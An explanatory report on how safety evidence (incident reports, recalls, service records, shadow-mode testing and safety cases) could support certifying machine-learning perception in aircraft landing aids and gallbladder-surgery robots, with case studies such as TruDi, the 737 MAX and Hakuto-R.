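In experiments, supervisors encounter far more faults than they would at work. Records from systems in service avoid this problem because they cover real flights and operations, where faults occur at their natural rate. But to calculate a failure rate from these records, somebody has to notice and report each failure, and count all the flights or operations in which nothing went wrong.

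### How aviation and medicine count failures

European law gives pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers 72 hours to report an occurrence that could pose a significant safety risk. Their employer then has another 72 hours to notify the authority. The law also limits how far employers can punish people for honest mistakes they report. In the United States, airlines and manufacturers have similar duties to report specified failures.

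Airlines also log every flight and flight hour, because their maintenance schedules depend on them. Dividing reported failures by hours flown gives a usable failure rate, and flight recorders help investigators find the causes of serious failures. The rates are less reliable for small private aircraft, whose total hours the FAA estimates from a survey. The reporting system would also miss many perception errors. If a landing aid draws its box around a taxiway and the pilot ignores it, the pilot may never report the error.

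The FDA collects reports on medical devices in its MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience) database. Manufacturers, importers and hospitals must report certain events, and doctors and patients may report them voluntarily, according to the FDA's *Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience*. The agency receives several hundred thousand reports a year. Manufacturers submitted about 97% of those filed between 1997 and 2018, so the FDA learns of most reported events from the company that made the device.

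The expected number of reports about a device is

$$\text{reports}=N\times p\times r$$

where N is the number of operations, p the share in which something goes wrong, and r the share of those events that somebody reports. Engineers want to know p, but MAUDE contains neither N nor r. FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* therefore warns against using the reports to calculate rates, follow them over time or compare devices. A report does not establish that the device caused the event either.

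### TruDi: more reports after AI was added

TruDi is a navigation system that shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's sinuses. Its maker, Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, added machine learning in 2021, after about three years on sale. Until then, the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. It has since received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events, according to *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by Tuoi Tre News.

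The reports describe at least ten injuries between late 2021 and November 2025. One patient leaked cerebrospinal fluid from the nose, a surgeon punctured the base of another patient's skull, and two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery. Both stroke patients have sued, and one alleges that Acclarent aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of the new technology.

Acclarent denies the allegations, and Reuters could not verify them. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says there is "no credible evidence" of a causal link between TruDi or its AI and any injury. It says the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong.

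Reports in MAUDE rose roughly ninefold, from about 2.7 a year to about 25, but the data are not enough to show why. If surgeons used TruDi three times as often after 2021, and people reported three times as large a share of problems, the whole increase could have occurred with no change in safety. The FDA also sometimes receives several reports of one incident. But if neither use nor reporting changed much, the update made the device far more dangerous.

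It is also unclear whether the learned model was involved. Acclarent said its machine learning identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points chosen by the surgeon. Most of the injury reports concern the location of the instruments, which a navigation system normally determines by tracking them and aligning the patient's scan with the patient's head. The fault could therefore lie in the tracking, the alignment, the learned model, other software changed in the same update, or the surgeon's technique. To distinguish these causes, investigators would need the software version, scan, alignment and model output from each operation, as well as the number of operations done with each version.

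At least 16 reports alleged that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed the reports and concluded that its device had missed only one event. It attributed some of the others to problems with displaying data. The company declined to explain fully what went wrong in each incident, so outsiders cannot check its conclusion.

Reuters also counted 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 about devices on the FDA's list of AI products. Only 115 of them, about 8%, mentioned software, algorithms or programming. Some of the others may still involve perception errors, because a surgeon who sees an instrument displayed in the wrong place may not know that software caused the error.

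### What older robots' records leave out

Surgical robots have a longer record, mostly from machines whose every movement a surgeon controlled. Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues (2016), in *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, analysed 10,624 MAUDE reports from 2000 to 2013, which included 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions. Common malfunctions included broken or burnt pieces of instruments falling into patients and electrical arcing. Video and imaging problems made up 2.6% of the reports.

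The researchers used estimates of the number of operations to calculate a rate of about 83 reported injuries and deaths per 100,000 operations, or 0.08%. One of the papers cited earlier on robotic gallbladder removal found bile duct injuries alone in 0.72% of operations. Under-reporting may explain part of the difference. But a surgeon who mistakes one duct for another while using a working robot has no device fault to report, so most errors of human perception would never appear in MAUDE.

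If a robot rather than a surgeon chose the duct, the same mistake would be a device failure. Reports to the FDA could then rise even if fewer patients were injured. A fair comparison would need to count bile duct injuries in the same way for every operation, whether a surgeon or a robot identified the duct.

### Recalls of AI-enabled devices

In a recall, a maker removes or corrects a product that breaks the FDA's rules. For software, the correction may be an update. Recalls are firmer evidence of a problem than individual reports, because the maker has accepted that the product needs fixing.

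Three studies matched the FDA's list of AI devices with its recall records: *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025), *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), and *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025).

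| Study | AI devices | Devices recalled | Recall events | Most common cause or problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee, Kramer and colleagues | 950 | 60 | 182 | Diagnostic or measurement errors (109 events) |
| Ren and colleagues | 903 | 43 | Not given | Use that differed from what the maker expected (12 recalled devices) |
| Chen and colleagues | 878 | Not given | 162 | Software design (68 events) |

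The first two studies ended within three months of each other, but the first found 60 recalled devices and the second found 43, so even the basic count depends on how researchers match the records. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the figures from Lee, Kramer and colleagues.

"Diagnostic or measurement errors" is the category closest to a perception failure, but a faulty sensor could also cause such an error. Chen and colleagues list 42 root causes, including software design and packaging, but none for training data or wrong labels. If a network mislabelled the bile duct, its maker would probably have to record the cause as "software design", the same category used for ordinary programming bugs.

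Lee, Kramer and colleagues found that 43% of recall events happened within a year of clearance, about twice the share for all devices cleared through a 510(k). They also found that devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. Ren and colleagues found weaker evidence for this link. In their data, makers recalled 7.8% of devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. But when they modeled a typical device with no reported safety problems, they estimated the risk of recall in the first year at 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, and the plausible ranges overlapped heavily.

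The difference between physical devices and standalone software was clearer. Makers recalled 12.1% of products that combined software with a physical device and 2.1% of standalone software. Surgical robots belong in the first group, but 77% of the devices in this study were for radiology, where a doctor usually has time to look at the image again.

Ren and colleagues also searched MAUDE and safety notices from 18 European countries. They found no matching report or notice for 22 of the 43 recalled devices. They searched by product and maker name, so they may have missed some matches. Still, anyone relying on those two sources would have had no warning about roughly half of the devices before their recall.

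### Learned perception in certified aircraft

As of early December 2026, no learned perception function appears to have been certified for safety-critical use in civil aviation. The closest candidate is PilotEye, a Daedalean camera system that looks for other aircraft and alerts the pilot. AOPA's *Daedalean PilotEye* reported in October 2025 that no safety-critical AI of any kind had been certified for civil aircraft. At that point, PilotEye had passed two of its four audits, and the FAA and EASA were reviewing it concurrently.

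A sponsored article in AIN (2025) said that PilotEye would be certified at level C by the end of that year. In January 2026, the drone maker Destinus completed its purchase of Daedalean for $225 million, according to Aerospace Testing International's *Destinus completes $225m acquisition of AI avionics firm Daedalean* (2026). Neither the company nor the regulators appear to have announced a certificate since.

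Research has gone a little further than products. In their August 2026 paper, Christensen and colleagues cite work showing that a network for classifying runway signs can fit existing assurance processes up to level C. That work demonstrates the method, but the network would still need approval as part of an aircraft. Some small camera drones already use learned vision to avoid obstacles, but most do not need a type certificate, and their makers have no airline-style log of flights from which to calculate a failure rate.

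The European Space Agency's Φ-sat-1 satellite, launched in 2020, used a neural network to discard cloudy images before sending the rest to Earth. This is an example of learned perception in service, but a mistake would lose only an image.

Garmin's Autoland shows what authorities will certify when the sensing is conventional. If the pilot is incapacitated, a passenger can press a button and the system chooses an airport, flies there, lands and stops. The FAA approved it for the Epic E1000 AX, a single-engine turboprop, on 30 September 2026 (Comoglio, *FAA Certifies Garmin Autoland for Epic E1000 AX Turboprop*, 2026). A month earlier, the American, European and Brazilian authorities had certified a business jet equipped with it (AirPro News, *Embraer Phenom 300EV Earns Triple Certification With Autoland*, 2026).

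Autoland uses satellite navigation, stored data on runways, terrain and obstacles, and a radar altimeter to measure height near the ground. Engineers can specify the accuracy of each of these in advance. Autoland does not use a camera to find the runway, so it is a precedent for landing without a pilot but not for learned vision. It also would not work when satellite signals are missing, which is the situation vision-based landing is meant for.

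Autoland's emergency record is also short. The FAA first approved the system in 2020, and it made its first complete landing in a real emergency in December 2025. With one success in one attempt, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is 95%. The case for Autoland has to depend on engineering analysis, test landings, and the fact that the alternative for its passengers is usually a crash.

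### The 737 MAX: one sensor and a quick pilot

Conventional systems have also failed because they had wrong information about their surroundings. The Boeing 737 MAX had software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when the aircraft seemed to be pitching up too far. It relied on only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, small vanes that measure the direction of the airflow.

Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as only "major", assuming that pilots would recognise the problem and start correcting it within about three seconds. Boeing's simulator tests of pilots' responses did not reproduce the other alarms that a faulty vane would set off. During development, Boeing also increased how far MCAS could move the tail surface per activation, from 0.6° to 2.5°, without properly revisiting the earlier safety assessment.

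On 28 October 2018, an angle-of-attack vane on a Lion Air 737 MAX read about 21° too high, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The crew regained control with help from a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit. The rules required reporting, but the crew's entry in the maintenance log omitted the most useful fact, that they had switched off the electric trim to stop the nose-down movements, and this did not reach the people who needed it in time. The next day, the same aircraft crashed with another crew, killing all 189 people aboard.

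After the crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix the fleet could have about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime, even if 99 out of 100 crews responded correctly. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. Less than five months after the first crash, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing 157 people. Only one of the three crews known to have faced the fault in service recovered.

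The redesigned MCAS compares the readings from both angle-of-attack vanes and does not activate if they differ by 5.5° or more. A learned landing aid would need a similar check on its inputs. It would also need a severity rating that remained valid if pilots took 20 seconds to respond or did not respond at all.

### Hakuto-R: a correct reading rejected

The Japanese company ispace lost its Hakuto-R lunar lander in April 2023 because of an error in the opposite direction. As the lander passed over the rim of a crater, the ground below it dropped by about 3 km. Its altimeter correctly measured the sudden increase in height, but the software treated such a large jump as a sensor fault. The software then ignored the altimeter and relied on an estimate calculated from the lander's motion.

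When that estimate reached zero, the lander was still about 5 km above the surface. It continued to descend slowly until it ran out of fuel, then fell. From that height in lunar gravity, it would have hit the ground at about 130 m/s.

The software had a plausibility check, as a run-time monitor for a landing aid would. The check failed because ispace had changed the landing site after completing the main design review, while keeping the same altimeter and software, and its simulations had not adequately covered the terrain on the new route. An aircraft monitor that always rejected camera readings that disagreed with its inertial sensors could fail in the same way, since inertial estimates also drift. Its designers would have to decide what the monitor should do when a reading it has flagged as faulty stays consistent for several seconds.

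### When service history can count

DO-178C allows a maker to use service history as part of its case for airborne software. The maker must show that it controlled which version was in use, that the earlier conditions resemble the new ones, and that its problem reporting would have caught failures. The FDA also accepts relevant, reliable evidence from routine medical use.

Detection affects the arithmetic directly. If people or instruments detect only a share d of the failures, then n uses without a detected failure give a 95% upper limit of about

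$$p\le\frac{3}{n\,d}$$

For a landing aid, the limit for a major failure condition was one in 50,000 landings, and demonstrating it would take 150,000 landings without an error. If pilots noticed and reported only a tenth of the network's errors, 150,000 landings with no reported errors would support a limit of one in 5,000.

A maker could avoid depending on pilots by running the network in shadow mode, recording its output without letting it influence the flight. On most approaches, satellite navigation gives an accurate position to compare with the network's estimate, so a computer could detect large errors. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each landing four times a day, would complete 150,000 landings in 38 days. The same fleet would need about 1,000 years to complete enough landings for a catastrophic failure condition.

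The landings would also have to cover the right conditions. If 2% of them took place in fog, 150,000 clean landings would include only 3,000 in fog, and the upper limit for fog alone would be one in 1,000. The frames and landings would be correlated, especially if the fleet used only a few airports. Because the network would not be steering, shadow mode could not show how its errors would affect the next image.

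Surgeons could use shadow mode too. A network would label the ducts in the video of each operation, and researchers would compare its labels with the structures that the surgeon clipped. They would have to follow the patients for months, because some bile duct injuries are not obvious during surgery. If the network labelled the ducts correctly in 7,500 operations, about 1% of the gallbladder removals in the United States each year, the upper limit on its rate of serious mislabelling would be 0.04%. But a human surgeon would have exposed the ducts in these videos. A robot that had to clear away the fat itself might produce worse views and make more mistakes.

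### How updates reset the count

PilotEye's networks do not learn in flight, and AOPA reports that Daedalean tests and validates each update before installing it on the ground. The version in each aircraft is therefore known. But strictly speaking, service hours, like test hours, restart at zero with each retrained version, even if a change control plan lets a medical-device maker release that version without a new submission.

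This matters more for smaller fleets. Fifty aircraft making four landings a day would need just over two years to complete 150,000 landings. If the maker updated the network every three months, no version would make more than about 18,000. Even with no failures, the upper limit on each version's failure rate would be about one in 6,000 landings, eight times the allowed rate. The large fleet in the earlier example could restart the count after every update and still finish before the next one.

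Updates can introduce faults. Chen and colleagues found that makers attributed seven of the 162 recalls to software changes and had not finished investigating another 37. Some updates also do not appear in public records. Lee, Kramer and colleagues could not count software fixes that makers did not label as recalls. A network's record could therefore look continuous even if the maker had replaced the model several times.

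Recorded images can reduce the work of testing a new network. If the aircraft stored its images and reference positions in shadow mode, engineers could run the new network on every earlier landing in a few days. They would have to leave out any landings used for retraining or for choosing between models. Once a network steers the aircraft, replay is less useful, because a different estimate would have led to a different path and different images. The maker would need new flights to test how the new network steers.

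## Putting the evidence together: a certification case for each field

Test sets, proofs, monitors, trials and service records each cover part of what an authority needs to know about a perception model. Engineers can combine them in a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

### How a safety case works

A safety case starts with a claim and breaks it into smaller claims until each one is specific enough to check. Part of the case for a cockpit display that highlights the runway might look like this:

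- **Claim:** the display marks the wrong place as the runway on fewer than 1 in 500 landings.
- **Evidence:** it made no such error on 1,500 recorded approaches.
- **Argument:** the recordings come from the same airports, cameras and weather as the airline's flights, so the error rate should be similar in service.
- **Assumption:** the airports will not change their runway markings.

If an airport repaints its runway, the evidence is still true but no longer supports the claim. If the assumption about the runway's appearance is written down, the airline knows what to watch for. DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, recommends setting out claims, evidence and assumptions this way for AI because outsiders can audit the reasoning.

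Aviation applicants usually meet the objectives in standards such as DO-178C and are not asked for a single document of this kind. The committees that wrote those standards settled much of the safety argument in advance. No committee has yet done this for the most critical learned functions, so their makers would have to supply more of the argument themselves.

A safety case can also mislead the people who write it. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case missed the danger, partly because the people preparing it assumed the Nimrod's long record meant it was already safe. Reviewers therefore need to look for evidence against each claim as well as for it.

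### AMLAS: a safety case for a learned component

*Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026) reviews proposed ways of assuring AI and finds no unified framework. One of the best-known proposals is AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), which Richard Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published in 2021. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the committee writing the industry standard ED-324 drew on AMLAS.

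AMLAS has six stages. For a network that finds the bile ducts, they would run roughly as follows:

1. **Scope.** Engineers work out which hazards depend on the network, such as a clip on the common bile duct.
2. **Requirements.** They turn each hazard into measurable requirements for performance and robustness, such as a maximum rate of mislabelled ducts, with and without smoke.
3. **Data.** They specify what relevant, complete, accurate and balanced data would be, then check the data against that. A dataset without inflamed gallbladders would probably fail here.
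4. **Learning.** They train the network and justify their choice of model and training method.
5. **Verification.** They test the network on data that its developers have not seen, and may add formal proofs.
6. **Deployment.** They test the network inside the whole robot and plan how to detect and record its errors in use.

Each stage comes with a template argument for the engineers to fill in, so missing evidence shows up as an unsupported claim. But AMLAS does not set a maximum error rate. Someone has to choose one in the second stage and show in the fifth that the model meets it, which again raises the difficulties with test hours and unusual images.

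### The runway sign classifier

*Runway Sign Classifier* (Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, 2023) is one of the most detailed published attempts to take a learned vision function through aviation's existing objectives. The system uses a camera on the aircraft to read the signs beside runways and taxiways. The paper describes three versions. The first shows the signs to the pilot, at level D. The second can warn the crew or brake automatically if the aircraft is about to cross a holding position without clearance, at level C. The third supports fully autonomous taxiing, at level A or B. The study covers the level C version.

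The researchers used two networks and a conventional program that compares their outputs. Different people built the networks, using different designs and programming languages. One network learned from images from the FlightGear simulator and the other from X-Plane images. If the networks disagree about the type of sign, or their boxes overlap too little, the program marks the output as invalid. The researchers argue that this architecture allows the system to reach level C assurance with each network needing only level D.

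They then examined 23 objectives that level C adds to level D, leaving out those that machine learning hardly affects:

| How they dealt with the objective | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Met it directly | 14 | Testing the networks against their requirements |
| Covered it on the trained model, not the final code | 4 | Checking that the code follows the design |
| Justified it by the architecture | 5 | Tracing the design to requirements, and structural coverage |

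The last row contains the problems that make neural networks hard to certify. Nobody traced the weights to requirements or found a meaningful coverage measure. The researchers argue instead that the second network and the comparison make up for both gaps. Their detailed analysis supports that argument for only four of the five objectives. For the fifth, which concerns how parts of the code exchange data, they say that conventional analysis would work but that they did not do it.

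The case therefore depends on the two networks rarely making the same mistake, and the study did not measure how often they do. The study set the minimum overlap between the boxes at 0.32 to keep the system available more than 95% of the time, and did not base this number on an analysis of missed errors. At that setting, two boxes of equal size can be offset by half their width and still count as agreeing. This may be acceptable for a sign, where the type matters more than the exact position.

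The images all came from simulators and showed signs at three airports from 10 to 16 m away. One network achieved an average precision of 100% on its test set, but a table tracing images to requirements lists only 48 images in snow. Even if those images were independent and a network made no errors on them, the upper limit on its error rate in snow would be 6%. The study shows that a developer can organise a level C case for a learned vision system using existing standards, but no authority has accepted this one.

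### A case built on measured performance

Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023) take almost the opposite approach in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*. Working on a runway-corner detector for the autonomous-flight company Xwing, they treat the network as a black box, much as engineers test hardware without examining every atom. They argue that the finished network and the test data are the most important records for certification, and that detailed training records are good practice but less critical.

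A separate certification team holds the test data, so the developers cannot tune the network to it. The team tells the developers what kinds of conditions caused failures but does not give them the images. The developers also train the network on every runway the airline uses, which Durand and colleagues call "healthy" overfitting. This makes sense for a cargo airline with a fixed list of airports, but the evidence would not cover a diversion to an unlisted airport.

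Durand and colleagues set an example target of one failure in 10,000 approaches and used an adaptive search to estimate the failure rate in simulation. They stopped the search early to show what an applicant could do after missing the target. The estimate was 5.8 failures in 1,000 approaches, 58 times the target. One remedy was to activate the detector only within two nautical miles of the runway, where it performed better. At 70 m/s, however, the aircraft would cover that distance in 53 seconds, so the crew would have less time to deal with an error.

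The example search varied only distance and descent angle, and the real test images came from nine flights. Even if the detector had made no errors on those images, the upper limit on its failure rate per flight would have been 28%. The method measures the right thing, but its estimate depends on how well the simulator represents real approaches.

### A landing aid: display or steering

Suppose an airline wants the network to highlight the runway on a display in clear weather, when the crew also has a working radio beam. A wrong marking would probably be a minor failure condition, limited to one in 1,000 flight hours. At one landing per two-hour flight, the limit is one in 500 landings, so 1,500 landings without an error would support a claim that the network meets it. Ten aircraft making four landings a day each could record that many in 38 days, although the airline would need longer to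 cover different seasons.

The weak point is the "minor" rating, which assumes that pilots will ignore a wrong marking, just as Boeing's rating of MCAS assumed that pilots would respond quickly. The applicant should test this assumption in a simulator, using errors the network has made. If pilots sometimes followed the wrong marking, the failure could be major, and the applicant would need 150,000 landings.

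Now suppose the network steers the aircraft through fog after the radio beam and satellite signals have failed. An undetected error could be catastrophic, so the limit is one in a billion flight hours, or one in 500 million landings. EASA's ceiling and the draft standard would keep the network at level C, so the design would need an assured guard with a monitor and a fallback.

If the network is dangerously wrong on 1 landing in 50,000, the limit for a major failure, the guard may miss only

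$$\frac{1/500{,}000{,}000}{1/50{,}000}=\frac{1}{10{,}000}$$

of those errors. Showing this with 95% confidence would take 30,000 dangerous errors, all caught. At the network's own error rate, they would take 1.5 billion landings to occur. Engineers could create the errors artificially, but then they would have to show that the artificial errors resemble real ones.

A better network would not solve this problem on its own, because the guard needs a separate source for the runway's position, and in this scenario the usual sources have failed. A more limited design would let the network steer only down to a height of about 60 m, where the crew must see the runway or go around. The pilots' view would then be a partly independent check. This design would probably make the worst outcome less severe, but the system would be useless in the thickest fog.

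### A gallbladder robot: highlighting or clipping

A system that highlights the ducts on the surgeon's screen can prevent injuries when it is right and cause them when it is wrong. Suppose surgeons injure the bile duct in 0.3% of patients. A correct highlight prevents 30% of those injuries, about the improvement that correct AI advice gave doctors in the endoscopy study described earlier. A wrong highlight leads 1 in 10 surgeons to clip the wrong duct. If m is the share of patients in which the network is wrong, the system breaks even when

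$$(1-m)\times0.003\times0.3=m\times0.1$$

which gives an m of about 0.9%. Showing that the network does better than this would take about 340 patients without a wrong highlight. The effects on surgeons are guesses, so the maker would need a human factors study to replace them. If wrong highlights misled half of surgeons, the network could be wrong in only 0.18% of patients.

A robot that clips and cuts without confirmation has no surgeon to catch its errors. If every wrong cut injures the patient, the robot must cut the wrong duct in fewer than 0.3% of patients just to match the surgeons in this example. Showing this takes 1,000 patients without a wrong cut. The maker would also probably need premarket approval, with a randomised trial to measure other injuries and the benefit to patients.

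The robot could reduce its dependence on one network by pausing before the cut and checking the ducts with a fluorescent dye. If the network were wrong in 1% of patients and the dye check missed a tenth of those errors, the rate of wrong cuts would fall to 0.1%. But the network and the dye check could fail on the same patients, so the maker would have to measure how often both fail together. The robot also has to detect when it cannot identify the ducts and hand over to the surgeon.

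The table compares what each function needs with what exists:

| Function | Requirement | Evidence that would satisfy it | What exists today | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runway display | Wrong marking on fewer than 1 in 500 landings | 1,500 varied landings without one | Rendered benchmarks and small sets of real flights | An airline could collect the data |
| Runway display | Pilots ignore wrong markings | Simulator trials with the network's real errors | Small studies of other faults | A trial of this display |
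| Steering in fog | Network dangerously wrong on fewer than 1 in 50,000 landings | 150,000 landings in shadow mode | About 30 automated landings in Airbus's ATTOL project | A large fleet running one version |
| Steering in fog | Guard misses at most 1 in 10,000 errors | 30,000 realistic errors, all caught | Monitors tested on a few artificial faults | Probably a factor of 100 or more |
| Steering in fog | Accepted assurance method | Guidance for level A | Drafts that stop at level C | No agreed method |
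| Highlighting ducts | Wrong in fewer than 0.9% of patients | About 340 varied patients, with each duct confirmed separately | Datasets such as Endoscapes, without the common bile duct | A new dataset |
| Highlighting ducts | Surgeons resist wrong highlights | A controlled study with right and wrong highlights | An inconclusive video study of other injuries | A study of gallbladder surgery |
| Clipping alone | Wrong cut in fewer than 0.3% of patients | 1,000 patients without one | Eight excised pig gallbladders and one live pig | All the evidence from patients |
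| Clipping alone | Robot stops when the anatomy is unclear | Tests on difficult patients | A model that wrongly confirmed 25 of 238 inadequate dissections | An error rate of about 10% |
| Clipping alone | Injury rate not meaningfully above surgeons' | A trial with about 20,800 patients per arm | No such trial | The whole trial |

### Start with low-risk uses and extend

EASA, the FAA and the standards committees want to begin with functions whose failures do little harm. Their best argument is that nobody can learn how to certify these systems without certifying some. A display that occasionally marks the wrong runway produces evidence about real errors while the pilot still has other guidance. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA also considers drones, cargo flights and experimental aircraft good places to gain experience. In its September 2026 paper, EASA calls for evidence in proportion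 to the risk and to how much people rely on the system.

Critics can reply that success at one level is weak evidence of success at the next. The limits for major and catastrophic failures differ by a factor of 10,000, so a fleet that easily demonstrates that it meets the first limit may provide almost no evidence that it meets the second. Approving a series of small extensions could also lead to a critical system that nobody would have approved in one step, as with predicate creep in medical devices.

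The gradual approach is slow as well. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA does not expect to approve any Level 2 system before 2035. Durand and colleagues' summary of EASA's roadmap gives 2025–2030 for that stage, so the date is uncertain. Supporters can answer that a delay is better than an early accident, which might set the technology back further.

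### Keep opaque models out of critical functions

The European Cockpit Association (ECA) and IFALPA, the international federation of airline pilots' associations, take a stricter view in *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*. They say an AI system should only present options, with its confidence in each, and leave the choice to the pilot. The pilot should be able to override any automation that uses the AI's output. They also want AI to meet the same certification standard as any other aircraft system, which in their view rules out black boxes.

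Their case is partly about responsibility. If a pilot and an AI system share a decision, it may be unclear who is liable, and people may then choose what protects them from blame over what is safest. There is also a good engineering argument. A reviewer who cannot see why a network works has little basis for predicting when it will fail, but can inspect a simple guard.

However, offering a choice of options is less useful for perception than for planning. A pilot can compare three airports when deciding where to divert, but cannot judge in fog which of three runway positions is correct. Leaving the decision to a person also assumes that the person will notice errors, and the studies of pilots and doctors give little support for that. EASA says that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough".

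Durand and colleagues object that allowing only interpretable models would limit performance and give up possible safety improvements. Some engineers are less restrictive than the pilots and would accept an opaque model behind an assured guard. But to check whether the model has correctly identified a runway in fog or a duct under fat, the guard would need perception of its own.

### Accept a system that does better than people

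Others would compare the system with the people it replaces. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation made this argument for self-driving cars in 2017, estimating that introducing the cars when they were only slightly safer than the average driver would usually save more lives than waiting until they were nearly perfect. The argument is stronger in surgery, where human errors of perception already cause most bile duct injuries. Refusing to certify a robot that would halve those injuries would also harm patients, although nobody would record their injuries as a result of the refusal.

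The difficulty is deciding which surgical injury rate to compare the robot's with. Suppose the robot operates only when the anatomy is clear, which excludes 10% of patients, and those patients suffer half of the injuries. Surgeons would then have an injury rate of about 0.17% on the remaining 90%, compared with 0.3% across all patients. A robot with a rate of 0.25% would look safer than surgeons if compared with their overall rate, but it would injure more of the patients it treated than surgeons would.

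A faulty update to a network could also cause the same error in every hospital that installed it, whereas a tired surgeon endangers only the patients on one operating list. Makers can release updates gradually and withdraw a bad one within hours, but this would limit the damage only if hospitals noticed it quickly, and some bile duct injuries take months to appear.

### Where the three positions differ

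Much of the dispute is over whether evidence of a careful process can replace a measured failure rate. Aviation has accepted this substitution for conventional software for decades. Dmitriev and colleagues rely heavily on process and architecture, while Durand and colleagues rely on the finished model's performance. The FAA has criticised ED-324 for relying too much on process. The certification company TÜV AUSTRIA (2025) sets minimum performance requirements according to risk and checks whether they are met with statistical tests on independently sampled data.

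That precedent does not apply to a vision network, which will misread some images however carefully it was developed. Process evidence can show that the labels are accurate and the test data are independent. This makes a measured failure rate believable but cannot replace the measurement. At level C, an applicant with a large fleet can provide both the process evidence and the measurement. At level A, measuring the rate is impractical, so approval would need either an independent guard or a new reason to trust the process.

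The other disagreement is about whether to use human performance as the standard. Medical regulators already do so in effect, because they weigh a device against the alternatives. In routine airline flying, this standard would not relax the requirements as much as people might expect. If one flight in five million ended in a fatal accident, showing that a landing system was no worse would take 15 million landings without a fatal accident. The 1,000-aircraft fleet in the earlier shadow-mode example would need about ten years to record that many landings, and the network could not change during that time.

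The comparison changes when the crew has no good alternative. An aircraft that is short of fuel, surrounded by fog and without radio guidance may be safer following a network with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 than trying to land unaided. Authorities could consider approving such a system for emergencies only, as they did with Garmin's Autoland. The maker would then have to show that the system does not activate by mistake and that crews do not start to rely on it when they could still divert.
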